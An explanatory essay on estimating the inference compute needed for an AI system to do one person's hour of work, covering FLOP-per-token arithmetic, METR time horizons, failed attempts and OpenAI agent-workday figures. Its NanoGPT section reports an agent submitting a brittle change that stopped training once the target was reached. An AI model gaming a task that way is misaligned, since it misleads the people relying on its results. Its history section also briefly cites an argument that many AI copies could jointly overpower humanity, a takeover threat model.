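# Estimating the inference compute needed to do one person's work

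## The calculation and what it is for

Inference is the running of a trained AI model to answer a question or carry out a task, and inference compute is the amount of arithmetic this takes. The calculation estimates how much inference compute an AI system needs to produce what a competent person would produce in an hour. Dividing the amount of arithmetic a stock of computer chips can perform in an hour by that figure gives the number of workers whose labour the chips could supply, on tasks the AI system can do.

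This number is most useful to people forecasting AI's economic effects. The research group Epoch AI sets out the usual argument that if scarce labour limits growth and AI systems can replace workers, the workforce can grow as fast as the stock of chips, which, unlike the human population, can double in a year. A narrower version of the argument concerns AI research. By Epoch AI's rough count, the leading AI companies employ about 10,000 people between them, not all of them researchers, so AI systems able to do this research might outnumber the humans doing it long before they were numerous on the scale of the world economy. In *The Adolescence of Technology*, Dario Amodei, chief executive of the AI company Anthropic, similarly writes that the machines that train a powerful model could afterwards run millions of copies of it, each taking in information and acting at roughly 10 to 100 times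 human speed.

Claims like these depend on how much computation it takes to do one person's work. An older method bases this amount on estimates of the human brain's computation. The bottom-up method multiplies the arithmetic a language model does for each piece of text by the number of pieces the work requires.

### Tokens, parameters and FLOP

A language model works on tokens, pieces of text that average about three quarters of an English word. Software splits the text into tokens and turns each one into a list of numbers. The model multiplies and adds those numbers using its parameters, or weights, which are the values set in training. Large models have hundreds of billions of parameters. Running a token through all the model's layers is called a forward pass, and it produces a probability for every token that might come next. The software picks one, adds it to the text, and runs another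 forward pass to get the next token.

Compute is measured in floating-point operations, or FLOP. One FLOP is a single arithmetic operation, such as a multiplication or addition, on two numbers in the format that computers use for decimals. A FLOP is an amount of arithmetic and FLOP/s is a rate, just as a litre is an amount of water and litres per second is a rate of flow. Confusing the two can easily make an estimate wrong by a factor of thousands, because there are 3,600 seconds in an hour and 86,400 in a day.

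In a forward pass each parameter takes part in about one multiplication and one addition. The model multiplies an incoming number by the weight, then adds the product to a running total. So a token costs about two FLOP per parameter. Many recent models send each token through only a fraction of their weights, a design known as mixture-of-experts, and for these the count that matters is the active parameters, N. The cost of a token is then about 2N. (This leaves out some arithmetic for relating each token to the text before it, which grows with the length of that text.)

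Inference has two stages, prefill and decode. Finn explains in *How fast can an LLM go?* that the model processes the whole prompt in parallel during prefill, then generates its output one token at a time during decode. The model also fills its KV cache during prefill. Epoch AI describes this cache as a store of "keys and values", intermediate results that let the model refer back to earlier text without processing it again.

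Each token takes about 2N operations in both prefill and decode, even though chips get through prefill much faster. Caching reduces the number of tokens to count. A system that works on something for an hour returns to the same instructions and documents repeatedly, and a token whose results are already in the cache does not take another 2N operations. Counting the full 2N at every return therefore overstates the arithmetic.

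### From tokens to workers

The basic formula is

FLOP per human-hour = 2 × N × T

where T is the number of tokens the AI system must process to produce one human-equivalent hour, meaning an amount of finished work that a competent person would need an hour to do. The machine's own clock does not enter into it. If the system finishes in four minutes, the result is still one hour of work and the FLOP are the same.

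Take a model with 100 billion active parameters and suppose that an hour of work takes 30,000 tokens, which is about the speed of human thought converted into tokens. Then

2 × 10^11 × 3×10^4 = 6×10^15 FLOP per human-hour.

Dividing by 3,600 gives the rate at which a machine must compute to keep pace with one person, about 1.7×10^12 FLOP/s.

The number of workers a compute budget can support is the budget divided by the compute one worker needs. If a company's chips deliver 10^18 FLOP/s of useful arithmetic after all losses, and each worker needs 1.7×10^12 FLOP/s, the chips can run about 600,000 workers at once at human pace. A person works roughly 2,000 hours a year, but a machine can run for all 8,760, so each of the 600,000 supplies as many hours in a year as 4.38 people. The chips are therefore equivalent to about 2.6 million human workers. Annual totals give the same answer. The chips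 deliver 3.15×10^25 FLOP in a year, and dividing that by the 1.2×10^19 FLOP needed for one person's year (2,000 hours at 6×10^15 FLOP per hour) again gives about 2.6 million.

| Quantity | Formula | Minimal example |
|---|---|---|
| Cost of one human-hour | 2 × N × T | 6×10^15 FLOP |
| Rate for one worker at human pace | 2 × N × T ÷ 3,600 | 1.7×10^12 FLOP/s |
| Cost of one worker-year | 2 × N × T × 2,000 | 1.2×10^19 FLOP |
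| Workers at human pace, from 10^18 FLOP/s | budget ÷ rate for one worker | 600,000 |
| Workers, counting annual hours | the line above × 8,760 ÷ 2,000 | 2.6 million |

Published estimates adjust for working hours in different ways. Comparing a machine that runs 24 hours a day with a person who works eight gives a factor of 3, and accounting for weekends and holidays raises it to 4.38. Estimates that count copies running at once make no adjustment. Two estimates with identical inputs can therefore differ fourfold, and it is often unclear from the labels "workers", "copies" and "instances" which method was used.

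Another mistake is to multiply the final number of workers by AI's speed advantage over people. A copy that works ten times as fast as a person gets through ten times as many tokens a second, so it uses ten times the FLOP/s. It counts as ten workers but also uses ten workers' share of the chips, so the total already includes its speed.

The formula is a product, so an error in any one input changes the result by the same factor. If the true T is 300,000 instead of 30,000, the compute needed for an hour of work rises tenfold and the estimate of 2.6 million workers falls to 260,000.

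### Starting from the brain

Before language models made it possible to count tokens, the natural basis for the estimate was the human brain. If the brain performs the equivalent of a certain number of FLOP/s, the reasoning goes, a computer with that many FLOP/s can do a person's work. The usual figure is 10^15 FLOP/s, or 3.6×10^18 FLOP over an hour, which is 600 times the compute in the minimal example.

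The figure draws heavily on Carlsmith (2020), *How Much Computational Power Does It Take to Match the Human Brain?*. Carlsmith wrote the study for the grant-maker Open Philanthropy, drawing on conversations with more than 30 experts, and estimated the computation needed in several ways. One method adds up the computation it would take to model the brain's mechanisms in enough detail to reproduce its abilities. Another takes a part of the brain whose function artificial systems can already approximate, such as the retina, and scales up to the whole brain. A third uses the brain's energy consumption and the physical minimum energy that computation requires to set an upper limit. Carlsmith gave most weight to the first method, which yielded a plausible range of 10^13 to 10^17 FLOP/s, and concluded that 10^15 FLOP/s would more likely than not be enough to match the brain's performance.

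The method needs a stronger claim than that 10^15 FLOP/s is enough. Carlsmith says that these routes don't directly indicate the minimum, since the most efficient way to do a task may be nothing like the brain's way, and that 10^15 is not a unique "equivalent" of the brain. The estimate also assumes the right software, which might be very hard to write or train, and enough memory and bandwidth to sustain that rate of computation. If 10^15 FLOP/s is enough for one worker, dividing the total FLOP/s of a stock of chips by that figure gives something like a lower bound on the number of workers the chips could support once such software exists. The figure is little guide to how much compute today's software needs.

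The token method has the opposite strengths. It starts from existing systems, whose computation per token can be calculated from their design, and it applies only to work they can already do. Its weakness is T. Using 30,000 tokens an hour assumes that a token from the model accomplishes as much as a token of human thought, which the calculation doesn't establish.

These assumptions account for the gap. The brain figure counts the compute of an entire brain every second, whatever the task, while the token figure counts one forward pass through 100 billion parameters about eight times a second. To match the brain figure, the same model would have to use 18 million tokens per hour of work, or 5,000 a second. At 30,000 tokens an hour, the model would instead need 60 trillion active parameters. Uncertainty about the brain cannot close the gap on its own, because even the bottom of Carlsmith's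 range, 10^13 FLOP/s, is six times the token figure. The top of the range is 60,000 times the token figure.

The V100, an Nvidia chip that Carlsmith lists at about $10,000, has a capacity of about 10^14 FLOP/s. That is enough compute for a tenth of a worker by the brain method, and for 60 workers by the token method with the minimal example's inputs and no losses.

Epoch AI has set the two methods side by side for a single company. It estimates that OpenAI can devote about 10^25 FLOP a day to inference and that this supplies about 7 million digital workers, within a very wide range. It then says that the brain-based method, applied to the same compute, gives around 100,000 workers, "around 500× smaller". The published figures do not support the 500:

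- A brain at 10^15 FLOP/s uses 10^15 × 86,400 = 8.64×10^19 FLOP a day.
- 10^25 ÷ 8.64×10^19 ≈ 116,000 workers.
- 7,000,000 ÷ 116,000 ≈ 60.

So the gap is about 60-fold. A 500-fold gap would require about 58 million workers. One of Epoch AI's two methods, which uses only the speed of human thought, does give 80 million. The 500-fold figure may be left over from a different central estimate, but this is a guess.

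Even a factor of 60 overstates the gap, because Epoch AI's 7 million are people working eight-hour days, while its calculation has each brain computing for 24 hours. A brain computing for eight hours uses 2.88×10^19 FLOP, so the daily compute budget covers about 347,000 brains, and the gap shrinks to a factor of about 20.

The methods differ by a factor of 20 here but by 600 in the minimal example because Epoch AI's central estimate implies more compute per worker. Spread over 7 million people for eight hours each, 10^25 FLOP comes to about 1.8×10^17 FLOP per human-hour, 30 times the figure in the example. Most of that difference comes from the number of tokens, because Epoch AI gives weight to measurements in which a model used far more than 30,000 tokens on an hour's work. The more tokens a model needs, the closer its compute comes to the brain figure. The token method is the better guide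 for work that AI systems can already do, since someone can run the system and count the tokens. The brain figure still has some use as a rough check for a future system of unknown design.

### How the estimate developed

The first widely read estimates were in FLOP, not tokens. In 2022, Holden Karnofsky, then at Open Philanthropy, estimated how large a population of human-level AI systems might be, because a population comparable to humanity's could be dangerous even if no single system was cleverer than a person. In Cold Takes' *AI Could Defeat All Of Us Combined*, he assumed that such a system would take 10^30 FLOP to train and 10^14 FLOP/s to run. Both figures came from a report by Ajeya Cotra that based its forecasts on the human brain, though Karnofsky used a tenth of the report's central value for running the system. The compute used for training could therefore run one copy for 10^30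 ÷ 10^14 = 10^16 seconds, or about 300 million years, which is equivalent to running about 300 million copies for a year each.

Karnofsky's argument from training to running is still used. Training a model takes far more computation than running it once, so a developer who has just finished training already owns enough hardware to run an enormous number of copies. Karnofsky treated that number as a starting point, since the copies could earn money to buy or rent more hardware.

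Tokens came in the following year. Lukas Finnveden, also at Open Philanthropy, worked out the relation in *Before smart AI, there will be many mediocre or specialized AIs*. In the notation used above, a forward pass costs 2N per token. Training costs three times as much per token, because the model must also run a backward pass, about twice as expensive, to work out how to adjust its weights. A rule of thumb from research on a model called Chinchilla sets the amount of training text at about 20 tokens per parameter. Training therefore costs

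3 × 2N × 20N = 120N² FLOP.

If the training run lasts t seconds, the machines deliver 120N² ÷ t FLOP/s. Inference takes 2N FLOP per token, so the same machines can then process 60N ÷ t tokens a second. Surprisingly, this rate grows with N. A bigger model needs more compute per token, but its training requires so much more hardware that the developer can still process more tokens a second. With 10^14 parameters and a year of training, the formula gives about 200 million tokens a second.

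Finnveden also estimated a lower bound for the whole world. If people trained a model for a year on 10^21 FLOP/s, about a quarter of the capacity of all AI chips at the time, the same hardware could then produce about 23 million tokens a second. He assumed 4 FLOP per parameter instead of the usual 2, to allow for half the chips' capacity sitting idle. At 50 tokens a second for each copy, that would be about 500,000 streams of text. He deliberately did not call these streams workers, because he argued that when AI systems first contribute more to AI research than people do, an average token will be worth much less than a second of a researcher's thought, and the output will come from long chains of reasoning and many parallel attempts.

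Tom Davidson, a colleague of Finnveden's, took the step from streams to people the same year, with Finnveden's help. Davidson began with a guess that OpenAI's GPT-4 had taken 3×10^25 FLOP to train over about four months, which implies machines that deliver 3×10^18 FLOP/s. The Chinchilla rule suggested a model of about 500 billion parameters, hence 10^12 FLOP per token and 3 million tokens a second. Davidson then allowed 10 tokens a second for each task, a deliberately generous figure for everything a person writes, thinks and says, and arrived at 300,000 tasks in parallel. (With 1.5 FLOP per parameter in place of 2, which Davidson also tried, the answer is 424,000.)

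This calculation already uses the formula 2 × N × T. Ten tokens a second is 36,000 an hour, so Davidson's worker needs 3.6×10^16 FLOP per human-hour. That is six times the figure in the minimal example, almost entirely because the assumed model is five times larger. His projections also follow Finnveden's logic. A successor with ten times the parameters and ten times the training data takes a hundred times the compute to train but only ten times as much to run. The number of parallel tasks therefore rises tenfold, to about 3 million, and then to 30 million with the next generation.

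By 2024 other writers were trying different human speeds in the same calculation. Typing speed gives a little over one token a second and reading speed about five, and the choice of speed could change the estimated number of workers roughly tenfold, regardless of the model. Some also added a multiplier for models that need more tokens than a person to reach the same result, and considered values from 1 to 10,000.

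In its 2025 estimate, Epoch AI changed the sources of both inputs. For the budget, it used the number of chips OpenAI was thought to be running for inference, instead of inferring that number from a training run. For the tokens, it compared the speed of human thought with the number of tokens a model had used on software tasks that take humans a known number of hours.

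## Deciding what counts as an hour of human work

An hour of human work can mean an hour someone spends working or the work someone finishes in an hour. Estimates based on the speed of human thought use the time spent, even if it produced nothing, while estimates based on completed tasks use the finished work.

Finding an improvement can take much longer than tuning it. The NanoGPT speedrun is a public contest to train a small language model as quickly as possible. Contributors told METR, a research organisation that tests what AI systems can do, that most of their hours went into ideas that failed. One contributor spent about 20 hours finding a change that made training 0.7% faster, then three to five hours tuning it.

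The human-equivalent hour measures finished work. Time spent on dead ends counts if a competent person would normally run into them, so the 0.7% change counts as about 25 human-equivalent hours. An AI system that made the change would supply those 25 hours whether it went straight to the answer with few tokens or used many trying hundreds of bad ideas first. This definition suits a labour estimate because it ties the tokens to something an employer would pay for.

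Its drawback is that someone has to know how long the work takes a person, which is hard to judge from the finished product. METR had a language model estimate the hours behind NanoGPT changes from the code and the discussion around it. One change had taken its author about 40 hours, much of it spent reading and experimenting, but the model estimated about seven. Across the six changes for which METR also had the contributors' own figures, the model's total was about 37% too low. Underestimating the human hours by that much makes T, the tokens per human-hour, almost 60% too high.

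### The reference person

"A competent person" could be a newcomer, a veteran of the project or a paid test subject. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, a page that METR updates as new models appear, relies mostly on paid test subjects, who are skilled professionals in software, machine learning or cybersecurity with about five years' experience on average. METR generally gives them the same instructions and tools as the AI agents and asks them to work as fast as they can. But they start each task without prior context, and METR compares them to a new hire or a freelancer. METR thinks its times probably overstate how long the same work takes an expert who does it every day.

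Johnston, Holtz and colleagues use a different measure in *The Shift to Agentic AI*. They sized requests to Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, by the hours an "experienced human" would need. An "eight-hour task" may not be the same size under both methods.

Suppose an agent uses 400,000 tokens on a repair that takes a freelancer four hours and the engineer who maintains the software one hour. T is 100,000 tokens per hour if we use the freelancer's time and 400,000 if we use the engineer's, so the freelancer's time implies that the same chips could supply four times as many workers. The freelancer is the right comparison for work that a firm would otherwise contract out, and the engineer is the right one for replacing permanent staff. An estimate of how many permanent staff could be replaced will therefore tend to be too high if it uses the times of METR's test subjects.

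METR's method also has a bias in the other direction, because it averages only successful human attempts and leaves out the hours people spent on failed ones. An estimate that counts an AI system's failures but not people's overstates the compute the system needs to do an hour of human work.

How much work an hour contains also depends on the reference person's tools. METR's *Measuring AI Uplift on a Fixed Research Task* (2026) describes a pilot experiment in which people had eight hours to speed up a program for training a model, with help from one of two AI models. People with the newer model, Fable 5, needed about 4.4 hours to match what others achieved in eight with the older one, Opus 4.6. An hour of a person's work was therefore worth about 1.8 times as much with the newer model. If the reference person may use the latest AI, a human-equivalent hour contains more work after every release,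 and T rises even if the task stays the same. It is simpler to define the hour by someone working without AI.

### The time horizon

METR uses human working time as a scale of difficulty. An agent's 50% time horizon is the length of task, measured by how long a human expert takes, that the agent has a 50% chance of completing. To find it, METR runs the agent six times on each of more than a hundred tasks, mostly in software, and fits an S-shaped curve that gives the probability of success at each task length. METR also publishes an 80% horizon, which is shorter.

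The horizon measures task length by how long people take, not by how long an agent can run. An agent with a two-hour horizon may finish a two-hour task in far less time, because agents are typically several times faster than people on the tasks they complete. METR attributes much of this speed to agents taking fewer actions, because they often write a program in one go and have less to look up.

The time horizon doesn't measure how much compute an hour's work takes, since two agents with the same horizon may use very different numbers of tokens to reach it. A labour estimate can use the horizon to decide which tasks to include and to get a success rate for each length of task. But METR warns that measurements above 16 hours are unreliable with its current tasks, and that most jobs are messier than the self-contained problems it sets.

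METR also treats a task as a coherent piece of work that nobody could easily split up, so a thousand one-hour maths problems count as a one-hour task done a thousand times. They still amount to a thousand human-equivalent hours of labour, and an agent with a horizon of little more than an hour could supply a large share of them. A short horizon therefore limits which jobs an AI system can take on without limiting how many hours of suitable work it can do.

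### Paying for failed attempts

If an agent succeeds only half the time, the tokens in a typical attempt understate the cost of a finished piece of work. Let *c* be the average number of tokens in an attempt, *v* the tokens spent checking it, and *p* the probability that it succeeds. Suppose that each attempt is independent of the others and that the check catches every failure. The expected cost of an accepted result, E, is the cost of one attempt and its check, plus, with probability 1 − *p*, the cost of starting over:

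E = c + v + (1 − p)E, so E = c/p + v/p.

The compute for an average attempt and the compute for checking it are therefore both divided by the success rate, since failures need checking too. Dividing E by the human hours in the task gives T. Without the checking term, E is the "cost-of-pass" that Mehmet Hamza Erol and colleagues proposed in 2025, which METR includes in a review of ways to measure what agents can do.

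The table applies the formula to a one-hour task at 30,000 tokens an attempt, as in the minimal example. It compares checking by a model that spends 6,000 tokens on each attempt with checking by a person who spends ten minutes.

| | 50% success | 90% success |
|---|---|---|
| Attempts per accepted result | 2 | 1.11 |
| Tokens, without checking | 60,000 | 33,300 |
| Tokens, when a model checks | 72,000 | 40,000 |
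| Human minutes, when a person checks | 20 | 11 |
| Tokens per human hour saved, when a person checks | 90,000 | 41,000 |

The last row deducts the checker's time from the hour the agent supplies. At 50% success, the person spends 20 minutes checking to gain an hour's work, so 60,000 tokens save only 40 minutes. At a success rate of one in six, checking takes the whole hour and the agent saves no time, whatever the tokens cost. According to METR's review, GDPval, a 2025 benchmark of professional tasks, also includes the time experts spend reviewing and redoing the model's work in its measures of speed and cost.

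The average *c* must include failed attempts, which can be much longer than successful ones if a stuck agent runs until it reaches its token limit. If successes take 30,000 tokens and failures take 90,000, an agent that succeeds half the time uses an average of 120,000 tokens per accepted result. Doubling the 30,000 tokens of a successful attempt to account for the failures would give only 60,000.

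**Undetected failures.** Suppose that the check misses a fifth of failures. At 50% success it then passes 60% of attempts, and the apparent number of tokens needed per success falls from 60,000 to 50,000, excluding those spent on checking. But one in six accepted results is wrong, compared with about one in 45 at 90% success. A less careful check therefore makes the work appear to need less compute, while the errors it misses cause problems in later work that relies on the results. The formula also undervalues reliability, because it treats a rise from 95% to 100% as a saving of only 5% in tokens. METR points out in its review that such a rise can be worth far more than one from 40% to 45%.

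Automatic checks can miss many problems in an agent's work. METR scores its time-horizon tasks with programs, but in follow-up work it found that agents scored substantially lower when it judged their output as a whole.

The weaker assumption is that repeated attempts at a task fail independently, and METR has published figures that contradict it. An agent running OpenAI's GPT-5, whose time horizon was about 2 hours 17 minutes, attempted tasks that take people between 90 minutes and three hours. It succeeded every time on about a third of the tasks, failed every time on another third, and had mixed results on the rest.

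If an agent gets up to five attempts at each of three such tasks, one of each kind, and has a 50% chance per attempt on the variable one, it uses one attempt on the easy task, 1.94 on average on the variable one, and all five on the impossible one. That makes 7.94 attempts for an average of 1.97 successes, or about four attempts per success. The formula predicts two, because the average success rate on a first attempt is 50%. It also predicts that the agent will finish 97% of the tasks within five attempts, but here it finishes 66% on average. Allowing more attempts raises the number needed per success, because nearly all the extra tokens go to the impossible task.

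The remedy is to give up early and hand such tasks to people. Erol and colleagues' version of the calculation does this by choosing the cheapest of the available models and human experts for each problem. A labour estimate should exclude tasks that an AI system always fails, but include the tokens spent finding out which tasks those are.

### Agent-workdays at OpenAI

In *Research acceleration* (September 2026), OpenAI reported that by mid-August its research organisation was using 3.1 "agent-workdays" for every human workday. At the prices OpenAI charges its customers, the median researcher was using more than $600 of AI a day, and the researcher at the 90th percentile more than $7,000.

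OpenAI's follow-up in November showed steep rises. Agents ran for an average of 5.7 workdays per researcher per day in October, according to The Rundown AI's *OpenAI says agents finish nearly half of tasks* (2026). Median daily use had reached $2,400 and the 90th percentile $23,000, and agents completed more of their tasks without human help, as EconoTimes' *OpenAI Finds Coding Agents’ Estimated Success Rates Vary by Task* (2026) reports:

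| Estimated human time for the task | Unaided success, March | Unaided success, October |
|---|---|---|
| 2 to 4 hours | 23% | 46% |
| 4 to 8 hours | 13% | 35% |

An agent-workday is eight hours of an agent's running time, not the amount of work a person does in a day. Converting agent-workdays to human workdays would require multiplying them by the agents' speed relative to people and by the share of running time that leads to accepted work, then subtracting the time people spend helping. At a success rate of 35%, October's 5.7 agent-workdays amount to 2.0 human workdays before the subtraction if agents work at human speed, and 6.0 if they work three times as fast. The true figure could lie outside that range, since an agent that watches over a training run may log hours of running time for something a person would do with an occasional glance.

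The success rate used in the conversion is also uncertain. Between 1 August and 18 October, agents succeeded unaided on an estimated 79% of tasks that involved monitoring training runs, but on 25% of tasks that involved writing the code that runs finished models. An organisation's average therefore depends on what its staff delegate. OpenAI cautioned that its researchers may have changed what they delegate, so the rise since March may not be due entirely to better agents.

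The time people spend helping the agent must also be deducted. According to OpenAI's September report, people intervened at least once in over half of the successful four-to-eight-hour tasks of the previous six months, so counting only unaided successes would cut the success rate by more than half. Neither rate is quite what a labour estimate needs, because the agent's contribution depends on how long people spent helping, which the number of interventions doesn't measure. If a person spends an hour steering an agent through a six-hour task, the agent has contributed five hours of work, but if the steering takes five hours, it has contributed only one.

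Dividing the spending by the running time does not give a valid price for an hour of agent labour, because the running time is a total for the whole organisation and the $600 is the median researcher's spending. Heavy users account for much of the total but hardly affect the median. In August, 3.1 agent-workdays came to 24.8 hours of running time per human workday, so the division would give a misleading price of about $24 an hour.

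OpenAI's own percentiles show that the error is large. A tenth of researchers used at least $7,000 a day and another four tenths at least $600, so even if everyone else used nothing, the average was at least

0.1 × $7,000 + 0.4 × $600 = $940.

That already raises the price to $38 an hour. The average must be higher, because the lower half spent something and some of the top tenth spent more than $7,000. If spending followed a lognormal distribution, a common shape for quantities with a few very large values, the two percentiles would imply an average of about $3,800 a day, or roughly $150 per hour of running time. Using the mean instead of the median could therefore change the result sixfold, before any conversion from dollars to tokens.

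The two figures also have to come from the same month. Emberson analysed the spending data for Epoch AI in *Coding-agent use at OpenAI is doubling roughly every month*. Between mid-August and October, median spending rose about fourfold, while running time per researcher less than doubled. Part of the difference may come from a shift to more expensive models, which EconoTimes lists among OpenAI's possible explanations for the rise in spending.

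### When more agent time buys less

Even a careful conversion rate between agent time and human time may hold only for jobs of a certain size. In July 2026 METR proposed a measure that accounts for this, the expenditure horizon, which is the budget at which an agent and a person make the same progress on a problem. The agent makes more progress than the person on smaller budgets and less on larger ones. The definition assumes that an agent's returns diminish faster than a person's, which METR considers a good description of current agents.

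METR tried the measure on the NanoGPT speedrun. Entrants compete to cut the time it takes to train a small language model to a fixed standard on eight of Nvidia's H100 chips, and over two years they brought it down from about 45 minutes to under two. To estimate what human progress costs, METR interviewed two prolific contributors, who had put about 142 hours into six changes that together cut the time by 9.8%. It combined their answers with a language model's estimates for the other changes, and estimated that each 1% improvement took about 16 hours of work. At $150 an hour that is $2,400, which METR rounded to $2,500.

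METR then had six AI models try to improve on the 78th record, a training time of 85.56 seconds. Each could spend up to about $10,000 over five days, including the cost of its experiments, and had 32 H100s to run them on. The apparent gains from two older models, GPT-5 and Opus 4.1, proved to be noise when METR re-ran their final programs, so their horizons were zero. The other four had horizons between $600 and $3,300. Opus 4.8 did best, with an improvement of about 1.5%. GPT-5.5 came second, with an improvement of about 1% and a horizon of $2,300.

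These results can be converted into human-equivalent hours. At its horizon of $3,300, Opus 4.8 had done as much as a person would for the same money, which is 22 hours of work at $150 an hour. By the end of its run it had spent about $10,000, and its 1.5% improvement was worth 25 hours, so the last $6,700 or so added three hours of work. A person paid $10,000 would have worked for 67 hours and, at METR's rate, made training 4% faster.

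An agent's running time matches human working time even less well. A five-day run lasted 120 hours, or 15 agent-workdays in OpenAI's sense, and yielded about three human workdays of progress. The contest's maintainer, who reviewed the changes for METR, would have accepted only about 60% of Opus 4.8's improvement, which leaves 15 hours, or about two human workdays. The maintainer rejected the rest mainly because it was brittle. For example, one change stopped training as soon as the model reached the target.

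The hours depend heavily on METR's estimate of how much human progress costs. If a 1% improvement costs $1,000 of human labour, the same 1.5% is worth 10 hours, and at $10,000 it is worth 100. The horizon changes even more, from $120 to $14,400 for Opus 4.8. METR considers its estimate very uncertain and probably too low, since it leaves out the research papers that contributors drew on and the time they spent thinking about ideas. One contributor put that time at about 500 hours over a year.

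Experiments made up about 70% to 90% of the cost of most runs, and the agents' own tokens only a small part. The formula 2 × N × T covers only the tokens. When the work consists of running experiments on AI chips, the available chips must run those experiments as well as the agents, so they support fewer workers than the formula implies. METR attributes some of the expense to its set-up, which gave the agents constant access to all 32 chips. The human contributors it interviewed had each spent only $3,000 to $4,000 on computing across all their records.

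Even if one agent beats a person for $1,000, two agents may not do twice as well for $2,000. METR compares this to picking apples. An agent that can reach only the low branches strips them quickly, leaving little for a second agent with the same reach. A thousand agents on a thousand separate problems can therefore supply far more human-equivalent hours than a thousand agents on one problem, even when both groups run for the same time and use the same number of tokens.

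METR expects agents to eventually make more progress than people at every budget. The two curves will then no longer cross, so there will be no horizon to report. One could then price agents' work in dollars per 1% improvement, as METR did for the contributors' work.

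## Working out the FLOP per token

The rule of two FLOP per active parameter follows from how a model uses its weights. Nearly all the weights sit in matrices, which are rectangular grids of numbers, and in a forward pass the model mostly multiplies these matrices by the list of numbers that represents the token. If the list x has n entries and the matrix W has m rows of n weights, the first number in the result is

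y₁ = W₁₁x₁ + W₁₂x₂ + … + W₁ₙxₙ

Multiplying one row of an m × n weight matrix by the input vector takes n multiplications and n − 1 additions, so the m rows together take 2mn − m FLOP. The matrix has mn weights, so this is almost exactly two FLOP per weight.

Kimi K2.6 is a good example because its dimensions are public. The Chinese company Moonshot AI released it in April 2026 as an open-weight model, which means anyone can download the weights. Many of its matrices measure 7,168 by 2,048. Each has 14.7 million weights and takes 29.4 million FLOP per token, or two per weight. Adding up the FLOP for all the matrices that a token passes through gives 2N, where N is the number of weights in those matrices.

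The rule is slightly off in both directions, but neither error matters in an estimate that is uncertain by a factor of ten. It undercounts by leaving out small steps between the matrices, such as rescaling the numbers, which take a few operations per number rather than per weight. It may also overcount by including the table that turns each token into its first list of numbers, which is looked up without any arithmetic. In K2.6 this table has about 1.2 billion entries, or 4% of the active parameters.

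### Active and total parameters

In a dense model, every token passes through every matrix. In a mixture-of-experts model, most layers contain many parallel groups of matrices, called experts, and a small router picks a few of them for each token. The other experts add nothing to that token's FLOP.

According to the research firm SemiAnalysis, K2.6 has 61 layers, all but one of which contain 384 experts. The router picks eight, and one further expert handles every token. Each expert consists of three matrices of the size above, or 44 million weights, so:

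- all the routed experts: 384 × 44 million × 60 ≈ 1.01 trillion weights;
- the nine that a token uses: 9 × 44 million × 60 ≈ 24 billion weights.

The parts of the model that every token uses, mainly the attention matrices and the vocabulary, bring the active parameters to about 32 billion. The compute is then 2 × 32 billion = 64 billion FLOP per token. Using the total of a trillion parameters would make this estimate 31 times too high.

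Multiplying the total parameter count by the fraction of routed experts used per token, by contrast, underestimates the active parameters. Moonshot AI's larger Kimi K3 has 2.8 trillion parameters and uses 16 of its 896 routed experts for each token, so this method gives 50 billion active parameters. SemiAnalysis' *Kimi K3* lists the published figure, which is 104 billion. The method leaves out the shared experts, the attention matrices and the other weights used for every token, which make up about half of K3's active weights.

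Developers keep adding experts because extra experts improve a model without raising its FLOP per token. In experiments for the technical report *Kimi K2* (2025), a design with eight experts for every active one needed 1.69 times as much training compute as a design with 48 to predict text equally accurately. The resulting model has a similar architecture to DeepSeek-V3 and 54% more parameters, but fewer active ones (32.6 billion against 37 billion). However, the chips must store all the experts. In decode, where reading weights from memory takes longer than the arithmetic, 1.5 times the experts means about 1.5 times the memory traffic, according to an analysis on Moonshot AI's website. This lowers the number of tokens a chip can produce.

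The best open-weight models differ widely in size. Moonshot AI released the weights of Kimi K3.1 Pro in November 2026. *月之暗面 2.8 万亿参数 Kimi K3.1 Pro 开放权重，登顶 Agent Arena 开源模型榜* (问舟, 2026) puts its active parameters at about 104 billion, the same as K3's, and reports that it ranked first among open-weight models and 13th overall on an agent leaderboard. The other models in the table came out earlier in the year. *DeepSeek-V4* (2026) gives the sizes of DeepSeek's two models. The *A.X K2 Technical Report* (2026) uses Alibaba's Qwen3.5-397B-A17B for comparison. Both of that model's parameter counts are in its name, 397 billion total and 17 billion active. The figures for Nvidia's Nemotron 3 Ultra come from a model directory, Best AI Roundup's *MoonshotAI*, and are less certain.

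| Model | Total parameters | Active parameters | 2N, in billions of FLOP |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kimi K3.1 Pro | 2.8 trillion | 104 billion | 208 |
| Nemotron 3 Ultra | 550 billion | 55 billion | 110 |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 1.6 trillion | 49 billion | 98 |
| Kimi K2.6 | 1 trillion | 32 billion | 64 |
| Qwen3.5-397B-A17B | 397 billion | 17 billion | 34 |
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash | 284 billion | 13 billion | 26 |

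### The attention term

The 2N rule leaves out attention, the mechanism that relates each token to the text before it.

Each layer has several attention heads that work side by side. For every token, a head computes a query, a key and a value, each of which is a list of numbers. To process a new token, the head multiplies the token's query by the key of an earlier token, entry by entry, and adds up the products. The result is a score for how relevant the earlier token is. The head then adds up the values of all the earlier tokens, weighted by their scores. If queries and keys have d_k entries and values have d_v, each earlier token costs 2 × d_k FLOP for the score and 2 × d_v for the weighted sum. Epoch AI therefore writes the cost of attention per token as

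2 × (d_k + d_v) × context length × heads × layers

where the context length is the number of tokens the model looks back on, "heads" is the number of heads in a layer, and "layers" is the number of layers. The full cost of a token is 2N plus this term.

K2.6 has 64 heads in each of its 61 layers. Its keys have 192 entries, 64 of which encode the token's position, and its values have 128. Each token of context therefore adds

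2 × (192 + 128) × 64 × 61 ≈ 2.5 million FLOP.

Attention takes as much compute as the weights when the context reaches about 25,600 tokens (64 billion FLOP for the weights divided by 2.5 million FLOP per token of context). Agents often work near this length. Epoch AI puts the average input of an agentic coding request at around 25,000 tokens.

### Why decode takes more arithmetic

The 2.5 million figure applies to prefill. In decode K2.6 needs more than three times as much, because of how it saves memory.

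A standard model keeps the keys and values of all earlier tokens in its KV cache. For K2.6 that would be 64 × (192 + 128) = 20,480 numbers per token in every layer. K2.6 instead uses latent attention, which stores a compressed latent vector of 512 numbers, plus 64 numbers that encode position. A matrix can expand the latent vector into the keys and values of all 64 heads. This shrinks the cache about 36-fold, so at one byte per number a context of 128,000 tokens takes up 4.5 gigabytes instead of 160. In decode the chips must read the whole cache for every token they generate, which takes longer than the arithmetic, so the smaller cache justifies a good deal of extra computation.

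Expanding every latent vector again for each new token would be far too much, at about a billion FLOP for each token of context. The software avoids this by rearranging the multiplication. If a key is k = Wc, where c is the latent vector and W the matrix that expands it, then the score is

q · (Wc) = (Wᵀq) · c

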